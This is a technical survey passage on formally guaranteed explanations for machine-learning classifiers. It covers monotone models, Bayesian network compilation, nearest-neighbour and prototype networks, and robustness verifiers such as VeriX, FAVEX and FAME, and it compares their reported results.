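Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, show that monotonic classifiers can be explained without an encoding. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, they fix those features at the instance's values and run the model twice, once with every free feature at its lowest value and once with every free feature at its highest. All the inputs to check lie between these two, so if the model gives both the same class, every input in between gets that class too. If the classes differ,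 at least one of the two inputs is a counterexample.

Their example computes a student's score as the larger of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional project. All marks range from 0 to 10. A score of at least 9 earns an A, at least 7 a B, at least 5 a C, at least 4 a D and at least 2 an E. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 0 on the project has a score of 9.5 and gets an A. The deletion loop then runs as follows.

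| Feature tested | Already free | Lowest score | Highest score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiz | none | 6.5 (C) | 9.5 (A) | keep |
| exam | none | 3.5 (E) | 9.5 (A) | keep |
| homework | none | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | free |
| project | homework | 9 (A) | 10 (A) | free |

The quiz and the exam are therefore an explanation: full marks on both guarantee an A.

An explanation takes two runs of the model per feature. On a bankruptcy dataset, this meant 24 runs, compared with an average of 1,217 for Anchors. In 64% of cases, at least one input broke the rule that Anchors returned. On a diabetes dataset, an explanation took 16 runs, compared with an average of 2,967 for Anchors, and at least one input broke the Anchors rule in 19% of cases.

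Like LIME, the procedure is black-box and only queries the model, but its explanations are fully guaranteed because the user already knows that the model is monotone. If that assumption is false, the two runs can agree while some input between them gets another class, and the procedure does not detect this. It is therefore best suited to models that are monotone by construction. Establishing monotonicity afterwards can be difficult, as Shih and colleagues point out for Bayesian networks.

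Listing every explanation is harder for monotone classifiers than for linear models. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with N features has at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 abductive explanations for a prediction. To list the explanations, they use the MARCO loop described earlier, with the two runs as its oracle. On a neural network that a separate tool had made monotone, listing all the explanations of a prediction took 106 seconds on average, and all but 0.02 seconds of this was spent running the network.

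### Bayesian networks and compilation

A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables that gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. As a classifier, it predicts one variable, such as a disease, from others, such as test results. When hidden variables link the features, the features' contributions can't be added together as they are in naive Bayes.

The usual solution is knowledge compilation, which converts the whole classifier into a form that is easy to query. Chan and Darwiche (2003) introduced it for naive Bayes in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, converting the classifier into an ordered decision diagram. This resembles a decision tree but allows branches to merge. Every path tests the features in the same order and ends at one of two classes.

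Branches of the diagram can merge when the remaining features determine the class in the same way. In the 20-feature majority classifier, for example, only the number of ones matters, so after ten features the diagram needs 11 nodes, one for each possible count, whereas a tree would need 1,024. Answering an entailment query means following the edges that agree with the fixed values and checking whether any of them leads to another class, which takes time linear in the size of the diagram.

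But the diagram may be very large. For naive Bayes with n features of at most b values each, it has at most a constant multiple of b^(n/2) nodes. With 30 Boolean features, b^(n/2) is about 33,000, while there are over a billion inputs. In 2018, Shih and colleagues extended the method to tree-shaped networks, with a bound of b^(3n/4), which is about 6 million for 30 Boolean features.

Compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. The proof uses a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For any such list, it constructs a classifier with one feature per number. Each feature's value places its number in one of the two groups, and the classifier's score is the first group's sum minus the second's. Swapping the groups reverses the sign of the score, so if no equal split exists, exactly half of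 the inputs have a positive score. An equal split has a score of 0, so if one exists, fewer than half do. Inputs with a positive score are easy to count on a decision diagram, so compilation must be at least as hard as the splitting problem.

Compilation is a poor way to get one explanation of a naive Bayes prediction, since sorting finds a smallest one almost immediately. The compiler used in the 2020 experiments accepts only yes-or-no features, so the researchers retrained the classifiers on recoded data for this comparison. It compiled only nine of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 GB of memory. For those nine, listing the explanations from the finished diagram took four to 20 times as long as listing them with the method for linear models.

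Shih and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier for the congressional voting records compiles to a diagram with 630 nodes. They list 506 different explanations across all its decisions, each containing at least nine votes. A correct method therefore could not have explained this classifier's decisions with only three to five votes, the number Ignatiev and colleagues reported for their neural networks.

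*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) gives an algorithm that compiles networks with any structure and any number of classes. The algorithm sets the features a few at a time and stops early if the values so far rule out a class. It tests this using the variables that separate the remaining features from the class and the features already set. If another class is at least as probable as the one being tested for every combination of these variables' values, no values of the remaining features can make the tested class more probable than the other.

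They ran the algorithm on 554 problems from five networks, with 13 to 30 features and a limit of four hours per problem. It solved 492, while a 2019 compiler solved 166. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the result had 2,453 nodes for a class of about 1.7 million inputs. The worst-case time is still exponential in a width that depends on the number of features and how densely the network connects its variables. For one network with 16 features, this width averaged 17.1, compared with 25 for checking every input separately. All 554 problems had two classes because the older compiler could not handle more, so the comparison does not measure speed with several classes.

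The compiled form can also give more informative explanations. Zhang and Darwiche describe a network that diagnoses one of three disease types from blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan. It diagnoses type 2 in a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan. The patient's blood pressure and heart rate form an abductive explanation. The compiled formula also shows that the diagnosis is type 2 whenever blood pressure is low or high and heart rate is normal or high.

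The formula also shows which changes are certain to alter the diagnosis. Blood pressure alone is a contrastive explanation, but changing it from high to low leaves the diagnosis at type 2, while changing it to normal alters the diagnosis. To find changes that lead to type 0, Zhang and Darwiche merge types 1 and 2 into a class, "not type 0", and explain why the patient belongs to it.

*A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) compiles a Bayesian network into a decision diagram that handles features with several values, as a step towards verifying the network with a SAT solver.

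### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training data and gives each input the class of the closest stored point. The query is whether an input that agrees with the instance on the fixed features can be closest to a point of another class. This is precise even though the classifier has no weights to encode.

For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the difficulty of the entailment test depends on how the classifier measures distance. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each feature, the oracle needs to test only one input for each stored point b of another class. This input has the instance's values on the fixed features and b's values on the free ones. Moving a free feature to b's value shortens the distance to b by the full amount of the move, and no other distance can shrink by more. Therefore, if b is the closest stored point to some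 input with the same fixed values, it is also the closest to the tested input. The same test works for Boolean features when distance is the number of features that differ.

With Euclidean distance, this test can miss a counterexample. Suppose the instance is (0,0), the stored points are (0,0) with class 1 and (3,1) with class 2, and both features range from 0 to 10. If the first feature is fixed at 0, the test checks (0,1), which is closer to the class 1 point. It misses (0,10), which is closer to the class 2 point, with a squared distance of 90 compared with 100.

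A linear programming solver can answer the query exactly. The squared terms in x cancel when one compares its distances to two points a and b, so "x is at least as close to b as to a" is the linear inequality

2(b − a)·x ≥ |b|² − |a|².

The oracle solves one linear program for each stored point of another class, so a query takes polynomial time. If the classifier takes a vote among the k nearest points, the same approach needs a linear program for each possible group of k neighbours in which another class wins. With 1,000 stored points and k = 3, there are about 166 million groups in total, so a MILP encoding that lets the solver choose the neighbours is more practical.

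### Networks that compare images with prototypes

Prototype-based neural networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, called prototypes. An ordinary network first turns the image into a grid of vectors. The model then measures how similar each vector is to each prototype, and a prototype's activation is usually its highest similarity to any vector. A final linear layer turns the activations into class scores.

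Prototype-based networks usually explain a classification by showing the most active prototypes, in the form "this looks like that". But the prototypes shown don't necessarily determine the class. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) builds on a method that adds prototypes to the explanation until they determine the class. The features in these explanations are activations instead of pixels.

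In the simplest version, the explanation lists the k highest activations. Every unlisted activation must then lie between the lowest possible value and the smallest listed one. Suppose that class A's score is a₁ + a₂ and class B's is a₃ + a₄, where the activations are 5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and cannot be negative. If the explanation lists only a₁ = 5, the others could be anything from 0 to 5, so class B could score up to 10 and win. Adding a₂ = 2 limits a₃ and a₄ to at most 2 each. Class A then scores 7 and class B at most 4, so the two prototypes guarantee class A.

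A more detailed version gives the distances between particular image vectors and particular prototypes. If two prototypes are 10 units apart and a vector is 2 units from one of them, it must be between 8 and 12 units from the other. Earlier work used such bounds for Euclidean distance. Soria and colleagues derive similar bounds for several other network designs, including networks that use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

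This arithmetic replaces a solver, and the large network that processes the image needs no encoding. However, the guarantee covers only the steps after that network. The reported similarities provably determine the class, but the explanation does not identify the pixels that produced them. The bounds may also allow combinations of activations that no image can produce, so an explanation can contain more prototypes than it needs.

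### A test for a new family

For a new kind of model, we first need to establish whether it has an exact encoding, and in which theory. We then need to know how hard a single query is in that theory, and whether a check designed for the model is faster than a general solver. The table lists the answers for the model families in this section.

| Model | Oracle | Work for one query | Smallest explanation |
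|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, naive Bayes | sum of possible drops | linear in the number of features | by sorting |
| Linear, rejected input | two sums | linear in the number of features | by 0–1 programming |
| Monotone | the model itself | two runs | no fast general method given here |
| Bayesian network | compiled diagram | linear in the diagram, which may be exponentially large | by search in the diagram |
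| Nearest neighbour, Manhattan | distance comparisons | one test input per stored point of another class | by hitting sets |
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | linear programming | one program per stored point of another class | by hitting sets |
| Prototype-based | bounds on activations | arithmetic on the bounds | not guaranteed |

A special-purpose check can replace the solver completely only if both its "yes" and its "no" are always right. The sums for linear models and the two runs for monotone models meet this condition. The bounds for prototype-based networks do not, because they can fail to confirm a sufficient set. Such a check still gives valid explanations, but they may be reducible. If the model has an exact encoding, the check can run first and pass only the undecided queries to a solver.

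The method can be practical even when its queries are hard in theory. SAT solvers explain random forests quickly, although the problem is coNP-complete. Whether the oracle's constraint language can express the model usually matters more, as support vector machines show. With a linear kernel, they are linear classifiers, and explaining them requires only sorting. A polynomial kernel multiplies features together, which linear constraints can express exactly for Boolean features but not for real-valued ones. A Gaussian kernel applies an exponential function to the distance from stored points. For real-valued features, a MILP encoding can only enclose this function between linear bounds, so explanations are sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

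Graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules by passing information between connected nodes, are easier to encode. If the connections are fixed, the nodes add up their neighbours' values and the activation function is ReLU, the model has the same parts as an ordinary ReLU network, so the existing MILP encoding is exact. Including the connections in the explanation requires a 0–1 variable for each possible connection, which switches a neighbour's contribution on or off through big-M constraints. The main obstacle is the size of the encoding, since a graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 possible connections and each node adds its own copy of every neuron.

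Linear constraints can only approximate the attention layers of language models, because these layers multiply input-dependent quantities together and apply softmax in the middle of the network, where the encoding cannot leave it out. The number of possible inputs of a given length is finite, since each position holds one token from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one can check whether a single position matters by running the model on every alternative token, but letting two positions vary gives 2.5 billion inputs.

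## Explaining large neural networks with robustness verifiers

Solvers that reason about the whole input domain can explain neural networks with a few dozen neurons. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the limit at about 20 ReLU neurons, and later work that sped up the queries still used networks with fewer than 100. Image classifiers can have hundreds of thousands. Methods that scale to such networks keep the deletion loop but guarantee the explanation only for inputs close to the instance. A robustness verifier, a program that analyzes small changes to an input, can then serve as the oracle.

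### Why exact solvers stall

Unstable neurons are on for some of the inputs a query covers and off for others. They make the query hard because the solver may have to consider both states of each one. An ordinary entailment query lets each free pixel take any value from black to white, so few neurons stay stable once a few hundred pixels are free. Deletion repeats such a query for every feature.

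A network is locally robust at a given input if it assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε of it. An input within that distance that receives another class is an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues could typically check local robustness in seconds or minutes for networks with thousands of neurons, because small changes to the input leave most neurons stable.

### Distance-restricted explanations

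Huang and Marques-Silva add the distance to the definition of a sufficient set. For an instance (v, c), a set S is sufficient within distance ε if

∀x ∈ D. ([∀i ∈ S. xᵢ = vᵢ] ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = c.

A distance-restricted explanation is an irreducible set of this kind. The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the sum of the changes to all features (the l₁ distance) or the largest change to any one feature (the l∞ distance). If the distance instead counts the changed features and ε = m, the restriction excludes nothing, so ordinary abductive explanations are a special case.

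Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier on three real-valued features that outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1,1,1), which has class 1, the only explanation without a distance limit is {1,2,3}. If x₁ is free, it can be 0, which violates 0 < x₁. If either x₂ or x₃ is free, it can be 4, and then x₂ + x₃ = 5 exceeds 4x₁ = 4.

The set {1} is sufficient within an l₁ distance of 1. If x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ can rise from 2 to at most 3, which is below 4. The empty set is not sufficient, because (0,1,1) is at distance 1 and has class 0.

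Working through the same classifier at other distances gives the following explanations.

| ε | l₁ distance | l∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | {} | {} |
| 0.4 | {} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.5 | {} | {1}, {2,3} |
| 1 | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | {1} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |

The l∞ distance lets all free features change by ε at once, so explanations generally have to fix more features than under the l₁ distance with the same ε. An empty explanation means the classifier is locally robust at the instance.

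Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of abductive explanations never falls as ε grows. Their own classifier is a counterexample under the l∞ distance, where the number falls from three to two to one between ε = 0.4 and ε = 1. However, a set that is sufficient within one distance is also sufficient within any smaller distance, so every explanation for a large ε contains one for each smaller ε.

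Adding features to a sufficient set still leaves it sufficient. The deletion loop and the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations therefore work as before, provided that contrastive explanations are subject to the same distance limit.

### A verifier as the oracle

Many modern verifiers use branch and bound. To prove robustness, the verifier encloses each unstable neuron between linear bounds and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over every other class. If this bound is positive, no adversarial example exists. The verifier also runs an attack, a fast search that adjusts the input step by step to reduce the lead. If neither succeeds, it picks an unstable neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and repeats both steps on each. MILP solvers work similarly, but the bounds here are designed for neural networks, and a graphics processor can compute them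 for thousands of cases at once.

Huang and Marques-Silva require three properties of the tool:

- It can fix chosen features at the instance's values.
- Every adversarial example it reports is genuine.
- If an adversarial example exists, it reports one.

Together these give a sound and complete oracle for distance-restricted queries. Huang and Marques-Silva call the second property soundness and the third completeness. This can be confusing because the verification literature usually applies the words to proofs of robustness, where a verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it can certify every true one.

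They tested the approach on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five classes and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The oracle was Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query. They explained three random points per network with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 on rescaled features. Explanations took longer to compute at the larger distance because there were more input points to search.

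These networks had more than ten times as many neurons as those that earlier exact methods could explain. However, part of the gain comes from answering an easier question. Each explanation also took only five queries because there were only five features, while explaining an image classification takes hundreds of queries.

*VeriX* (2022), by Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, applied the same loop to image classifiers. Its successor, VeriX+, also from Wu and colleagues, added binary search and better feature orders, and it checks the most likely rival classes first. Both tools can also explain a regression model, with a tolerance for changes in its output.

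### When the verifier gives no answer

Branch and bound can take exponential time, so practical verifiers stop at a time limit and return "unknown". In that case, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature, as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, and VeriX+ does the same. The final set is still sufficient but may contain features that could be removed.

A false report of robustness is much worse, because the loop then frees a feature it should have kept and the remaining set is no longer sufficient. Later queries cannot repair this, since removing more features never makes a set sufficient again. If the later answers are correct, the loop finds a counterexample every time and keeps all the remaining features, so the result can look cautious although it has no guarantee.

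These later counterexamples sometimes reveal the error. Suppose the loop is testing feature i, and the verifier returns a counterexample in which feature i still has the instance's value. This input agrees with the instance on every feature fixed before the test, so the set was already insufficient and an earlier proof was wrong. The check requires no extra queries, but the verifier may return a different counterexample that doesn't reveal the error. Rounding makes such errors a realistic risk even in leading verifiers.

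### Separating undecided features from the rest

If a verifier times out often, a user cannot tell which features in an explanation have counterexamples and which are there by default. Alessandro De Palma, Greta Dolcetti and Caterina Urban address this in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, which introduces a tool called FAVEX. It sorts the features into three groups:

- **Invariant**: the verifier proved that the feature can be free.
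- **Counterfactual**: the verifier found a counterexample when the feature became free.
- **Unknown**: the verifier reached its time limit.

The final explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features, but FAVEX also changes the loop by leaving unknown features free during later tests.

The researchers demonstrate this on a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. They use the l∞ distance with ε = 0.6 and test the features in order.

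| Feature | Unknown features stay fixed | Unknown features stay free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | invariant | invariant |
| 6 | counterexample | counterfactual |
| 7 | timeout | unknown |
| 8 | invariant | counterfactual |
| 9 | timeout | counterfactual |
| Explanation | {6,7,9} | {6,7,8,9} |

Leaving feature 7 free lets the search for counterexamples cover more inputs, so it finds them for features 8 and 9. De Palma and colleagues accept the larger explanation because it separates features 6, 8 and 9, which they regard as more important, from feature 7.

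The example also shows a weakness of this approach. The usual loop proved that {6,7,9} is sufficient, so the explanation {6,7,8,9} does not need feature 8, even though FAVEX labels it counterfactual. The counterexample for feature 8 relies on feature 7 also being free. The paper's definition requires that the verifier be unable to prove robustness when any single feature from the explanation is added to the invariant features. This explanation doesn't satisfy it, because the verifier can prove robustness when feature 8 is added. A second deletion pass over the finished explanation, with unknown features fixed, would remove feature 8.

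### Three ways to speed up the loop

FAVEX combines three techniques that reduce the time spent on queries.

FAVEX starts by testing large batches of features, halving a batch whenever the verifier cannot prove that all its features can be free. Wu and colleagues' binary search is similar. But when a batch has shrunk to one feature and the proof still fails, FAVEX tests all the remaining features one at a time. It tests the features that are easiest to free first, so large batches seldom succeed after this point. Batch queries also get only a tenth of the usual time limit.

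It also reuses branches. Consecutive queries often differ by one free feature, so the neurons split in one query may also be useful to split in the next. In the nine-feature example, the verifier split one neuron into on and off cases, then split the off case on another neuron. The next query started from the three resulting cases instead of rebuilding them.

The third technique narrows the attack's search. A failed attack still produces an input that comes close to changing the class. When the loop frees one more feature, FAVEX keeps the other features at their values in that input and searches only over the new one, from 128 starting points in parallel. This search covers a tiny but promising part of the permitted region.

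De Palma and colleagues added the techniques one by one. The table shows the average time per image, in seconds, for three of their experiments. The first column covers ordinary distance-restricted explanations of traffic signs, averaged over 100 images. The other two cover three-way explanations, averaged over only three images.

| Method | 100 neurons, traffic signs | 230,000 neurons, MNIST | 230,000 neurons, CIFAR-10 |
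|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 688 | 7,980 | 6,869 |
| Binary search | 477 | 9,165 | 8,284 |
| + branch reuse | 275 | 9,116 | 8,231 |
| + restricted attack | 55 | 5,407 | 8,305 |
| + switch to single features (FAVEX) | 30 | 4,447 | 6,533 |

On the small network, every technique helped, and the restricted attack helped most. On the large network, branch reuse made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the verifier having so many neurons it could split that a choice from one query was unlikely to suit the next. Binary search was slower than testing features one at a time, because the explanations were large and most batches failed. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the three techniques together saved only 5% compared with testing features one at a time.

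### Results on hundreds of thousands of neurons

The larger gain came from the three-way answer. De Palma and colleagues computed both kinds of explanation with FAVEX, allowing 60 seconds per query. In the table, "ordinary" means that undecided features stay fixed during later tests.

| Neurons | Dataset | ε | Pixels, ordinary | Minutes, ordinary | Pixels, three-way | Of these, counterfactual | Minutes, three-way |
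|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 | 255 | 160 | 10 |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 | 462 | 210 | 19 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 239 | 457 | 207 | 74 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 | 733 | 467 | 109 |

The ordinary loop found no counterexamples on these networks, despite running for up to seven hours per image. It kept features only because the verifier timed out on them. The loop stops freeing features once proofs fail, so the free region stays just beyond what the verifier can certify but too small for an attack to find an adversarial example. Leaving undecided features free enlarges the region with each timeout until attacks begin to succeed. The verifier then finds counterexamples quickly instead of using its full time limit.

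The explanations were less than 3% larger, but they were large anyway. On the biggest network, they contained more than half of the 784 pixels in a digit and about 70% of the 1,024 pixels in a photograph. They also took between one and two hours per image to compute. De Palma and colleagues had chosen networks trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of this size would probably be harder to explain.

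### Explaining a smaller network first

Replacing the network with a smaller one can also speed up queries. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues do this by merging neurons that behave similarly on the inputs covered by a query. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the fixed features are sufficient for the merged network and therefore for the original.

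Their example network has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes. At the instance (0,1,1), the scores are 15 and 46, so it predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the hidden neurons output between 3 and 5, between 3 and 5, and between 6 and 7. Their weights in the score of class 1 are 2, 1 and 1, so this score lies between 15 and 22. Merging the three neurons gives one neuron with a range from 3 to 7 and a total weight of 4, which widens the range of the score to between 12 and 28. (The researchers simplify the merging here. The full method also adds bounds on the error.)

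| Fixed features | Network | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| 3 | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

The third row shows why the method must be able to refine the merged network. Feature 3 alone is sufficient, but the smallest network cannot confirm this because the ranges overlap. Splitting one neuron off again narrows the ranges enough to confirm it.

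The algorithm follows the deletion loop and first tries to free each feature on a heavily merged network. If the ranges do not overlap, it frees the feature. If they do, it takes a possible counterexample from the merged network and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature must stay. Otherwise, the counterexample is an artefact of merging, so the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. Splitting can continue until the original network is restored, so the algorithm finds the same irreducible explanation as ordinary deletion.

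Compared with running every query on the original network, this cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR-10 photographs and from 23,504 to 10,235 for traffic signs. It also gave smaller explanations when time was short. After 100 seconds, its explanations of digits averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

The benefit of adapting the network's size varied by dataset. For digits, the best fixed size kept 50% of the neurons and gave explanations of 286 pixels in the same time. For photographs, a network with 90% of the neurons gave explanations of 311 pixels, almost as small as the adaptive method's 308.

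### Freeing many features with one certificate

Testing features separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe, because freeing two features together may change the class even if freeing either one alone does not. However, features that each allow a counterexample when freed alone can all be added to the explanation at once.

*FAME* (short for Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) introduces a certificate that does take combinations into account. It relies on abstract interpretation, a technique that encloses all possible outputs of a program, or here a network, without running it on each input. For each rival class i, a single pass through the network gives a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Let bᵢ be the value of this bound at the instance, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it within the permitted distance. Freeing a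 set A is safe if, for every rival i,

bᵢ + Σⱼ∈A cᵢⱼ ≤ 0.

This adds up worst cases, as when explaining a linear classifier, but uses a linear bound on the network. The total worst-case contribution of the free features must not exceed the absolute value of the negative number bᵢ.

With two classes, freeing the features that use the least of the budget first frees as many as possible. With more classes, each feature uses part of several budgets at once, and finding the largest set that can safely be freed is an NP-hard knapsack problem. FAME therefore uses a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. For example, with budgets of 10 and 20, the first of three features might use 2 and 8, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third feature and then the first. The second stays fixed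 because freeing it too would bring the total for the first budget to 12, above its limit of 10.

The linear bounds become loose when many features can vary, and bᵢ may then be positive even before any feature is free. FAME avoids this by first computing bounds for inputs on which at most m features change. It frees a batch of up to m features, recomputes the bounds with those features free, and repeats. It then tests the remaining features individually with the same kind of bounds. The result is sufficient for the network but may not be irreducible, because the bounds can be too loose to show that a feature is redundant. An exact run of VeriX+ with Marabou can remove any redundant features that remain.

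The table compares the methods on images that were not already robust, with ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. Times are in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, time | FAME, pixels | FAME, time | FAME then VeriX+, pixels | FAME then VeriX+, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
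| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations of the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger, so the claim that it "consistently produces smaller explanations" is too strong. On that network, a single batch gave explanations of 243 pixels on average and repeated batches gave 333, which is odd because repeating the process should only remove pixels from the explanation. The fully connected networks have only two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

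A harder test used ResNet-2B, a residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, on which VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. With ε = 2/255, a single batch freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated batches freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full procedure, although this adds individual tests to the repeated batches and should free at least as many pixels. With either figure, the explanation keeps more than half of the image and is not proven to be irreducible. *FAME* describes these as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Judging by its layers, ResNet-2B has roughly 6,000 neurons, far fewer than the largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained.

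### What a small distance explains

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, a free pixel can become slightly lighter or darker but cannot turn from black to white. The explanation therefore identifies pixels that, if fixed, guarantee that the prediction stays the same when all the others change slightly. Those pixels alone may not be enough to recognise the digit, because the guarantee also depends on the free pixels staying close to their original values.

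The size of the explanation depends heavily on how robust the network is. If no change within ε alters the class, the explanation is empty, whatever evidence the network uses. De Palma and colleagues explained digits at ε = 0.25 with networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2. An ε below 0.2 would have given many empty explanations. Robustness also affected their results for traffic signs, where a network with 100 neurons had smaller explanations at ε = 0.1 than one with 20 neurons had at ε = 0.05. Explanation sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the network and ε are the same.

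Wu and colleagues found that explanation size helps detect wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. This is plausible if the network is less robust on such inputs.

A small distance also tends to make contrastive explanations larger. When a pixel can take any value, changing one may be enough to alter the class, but slight changes usually have to add up across many pixels. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, irreducible contrastive explanations contained an average of 66 to 186 pixels for two fully connected digit networks at ε = 0.08, and 572 of 784 pixels for a convolutional one at ε = 0.15. Each explanation for the convolutional network took about 16 minutes with 30 queries running in parallel, whereas a sequential search did not finish any within four hours. An explanation this large describes a pattern of noise that makes the network misclassify the image,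 and it offers little help to someone who wants to know what would make the image a different digit.

Wu and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that unlimited changes can be too lenient and give explanations too coarse to be useful. The restricted guarantee may be what an engineer needs for a camera whose images contain noise of a known strength. A limit that excludes most other applicants is harder to justify for a loan application. A single ε also treats a change of 0.05 in rescaled income as equal to the same change in rescaled age, so the choice of scale affects the explanation. An earlier method for text instead let each word change only to one of its closest neighbours from a finite list.

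Computing explanations at several distances shows how much they depend on the distance. Starting with the largest is best because its explanation is also sufficient at every smaller distance. The deletion loop for a smaller distance can then start from that set instead of from all the features.

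## Judging whether an explanation is correct and useful

A correct encoding and a sound oracle ensure that an explanation is sufficient, but it may still not be very useful. For example, some of its features may only rule out inputs that never occur, or the reader may have no reason to prefer it to many others.

### Inputs that cannot occur

An abductive explanation must hold across the whole input domain, including unrealistic inputs, so the choice of domain can change the explanation. For example, the two-neuron network predicts class 2 at (1, 1), and class 1 has the higher score only when x₁ > 2x₂ + 2. When both inputs range from 0 to 3, the explanations for this prediction are {x₁} and {x₂}. When they range from 0 to 1, x₁ never exceeds 2, so the network always predicts class 2 and the only explanation is the empty set. If all real inputs lie between 0 and 1, the larger domain adds a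 feature to the explanation only because of inputs, such as (3, 0), that never occur.

Narrower ranges cannot exclude impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. That requires a constraint φ(x) that is true only for inputs that can occur. A set S is then sufficient if

∀x ∈ D. [∀i ∈ S. xᵢ = vᵢ] → [φ(x) → κ(x) = c].

The solver receives φ as an additional hard constraint. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) shows that the deletion loop and the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations still work, provided that the instance satisfies φ. If it does not, some sets of its feature values contradict φ. Such a set, together with φ, entails every class, so the procedure can return an "explanation" that covers no possible input.

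Constraints can only remove counterexamples, so every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is sufficient under the constraints. Contrastive explanations change in the opposite direction, because a change of class now needs a possible input as its witness. Yu and colleagues use a small decision list that predicts a person's income:

1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
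2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not listed as a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

For a separated man recorded as "not in family", the list predicts less than $50,000. The only abductive explanation is marital status, relationship and sex together, and changing any one of them can change the prediction. If every man recorded as "not in family" is separated and every husband is married, then sex is sufficient together with either relationship or marital status. Changing marital status alone is no longer a contrastive explanation, and relationship has to change with it, because otherwise the result would be a married man who is "not in family".

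### Learning the constraints from data

Experts can supply some constraints by hand, but Yu and colleagues also learn them from training data. Their method removes the class column and treats each value of each feature as a class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists short if-then rules that hold on every row. Extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions of 24 datasets they tested.

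The table shows how rules with up to five conditions changed the average size of the smallest explanations found. A binarised network is a neural network whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1.

| Dataset | Model | Abductive, no rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
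| Adult | boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Adult | binarised network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas | binarised network | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending | boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

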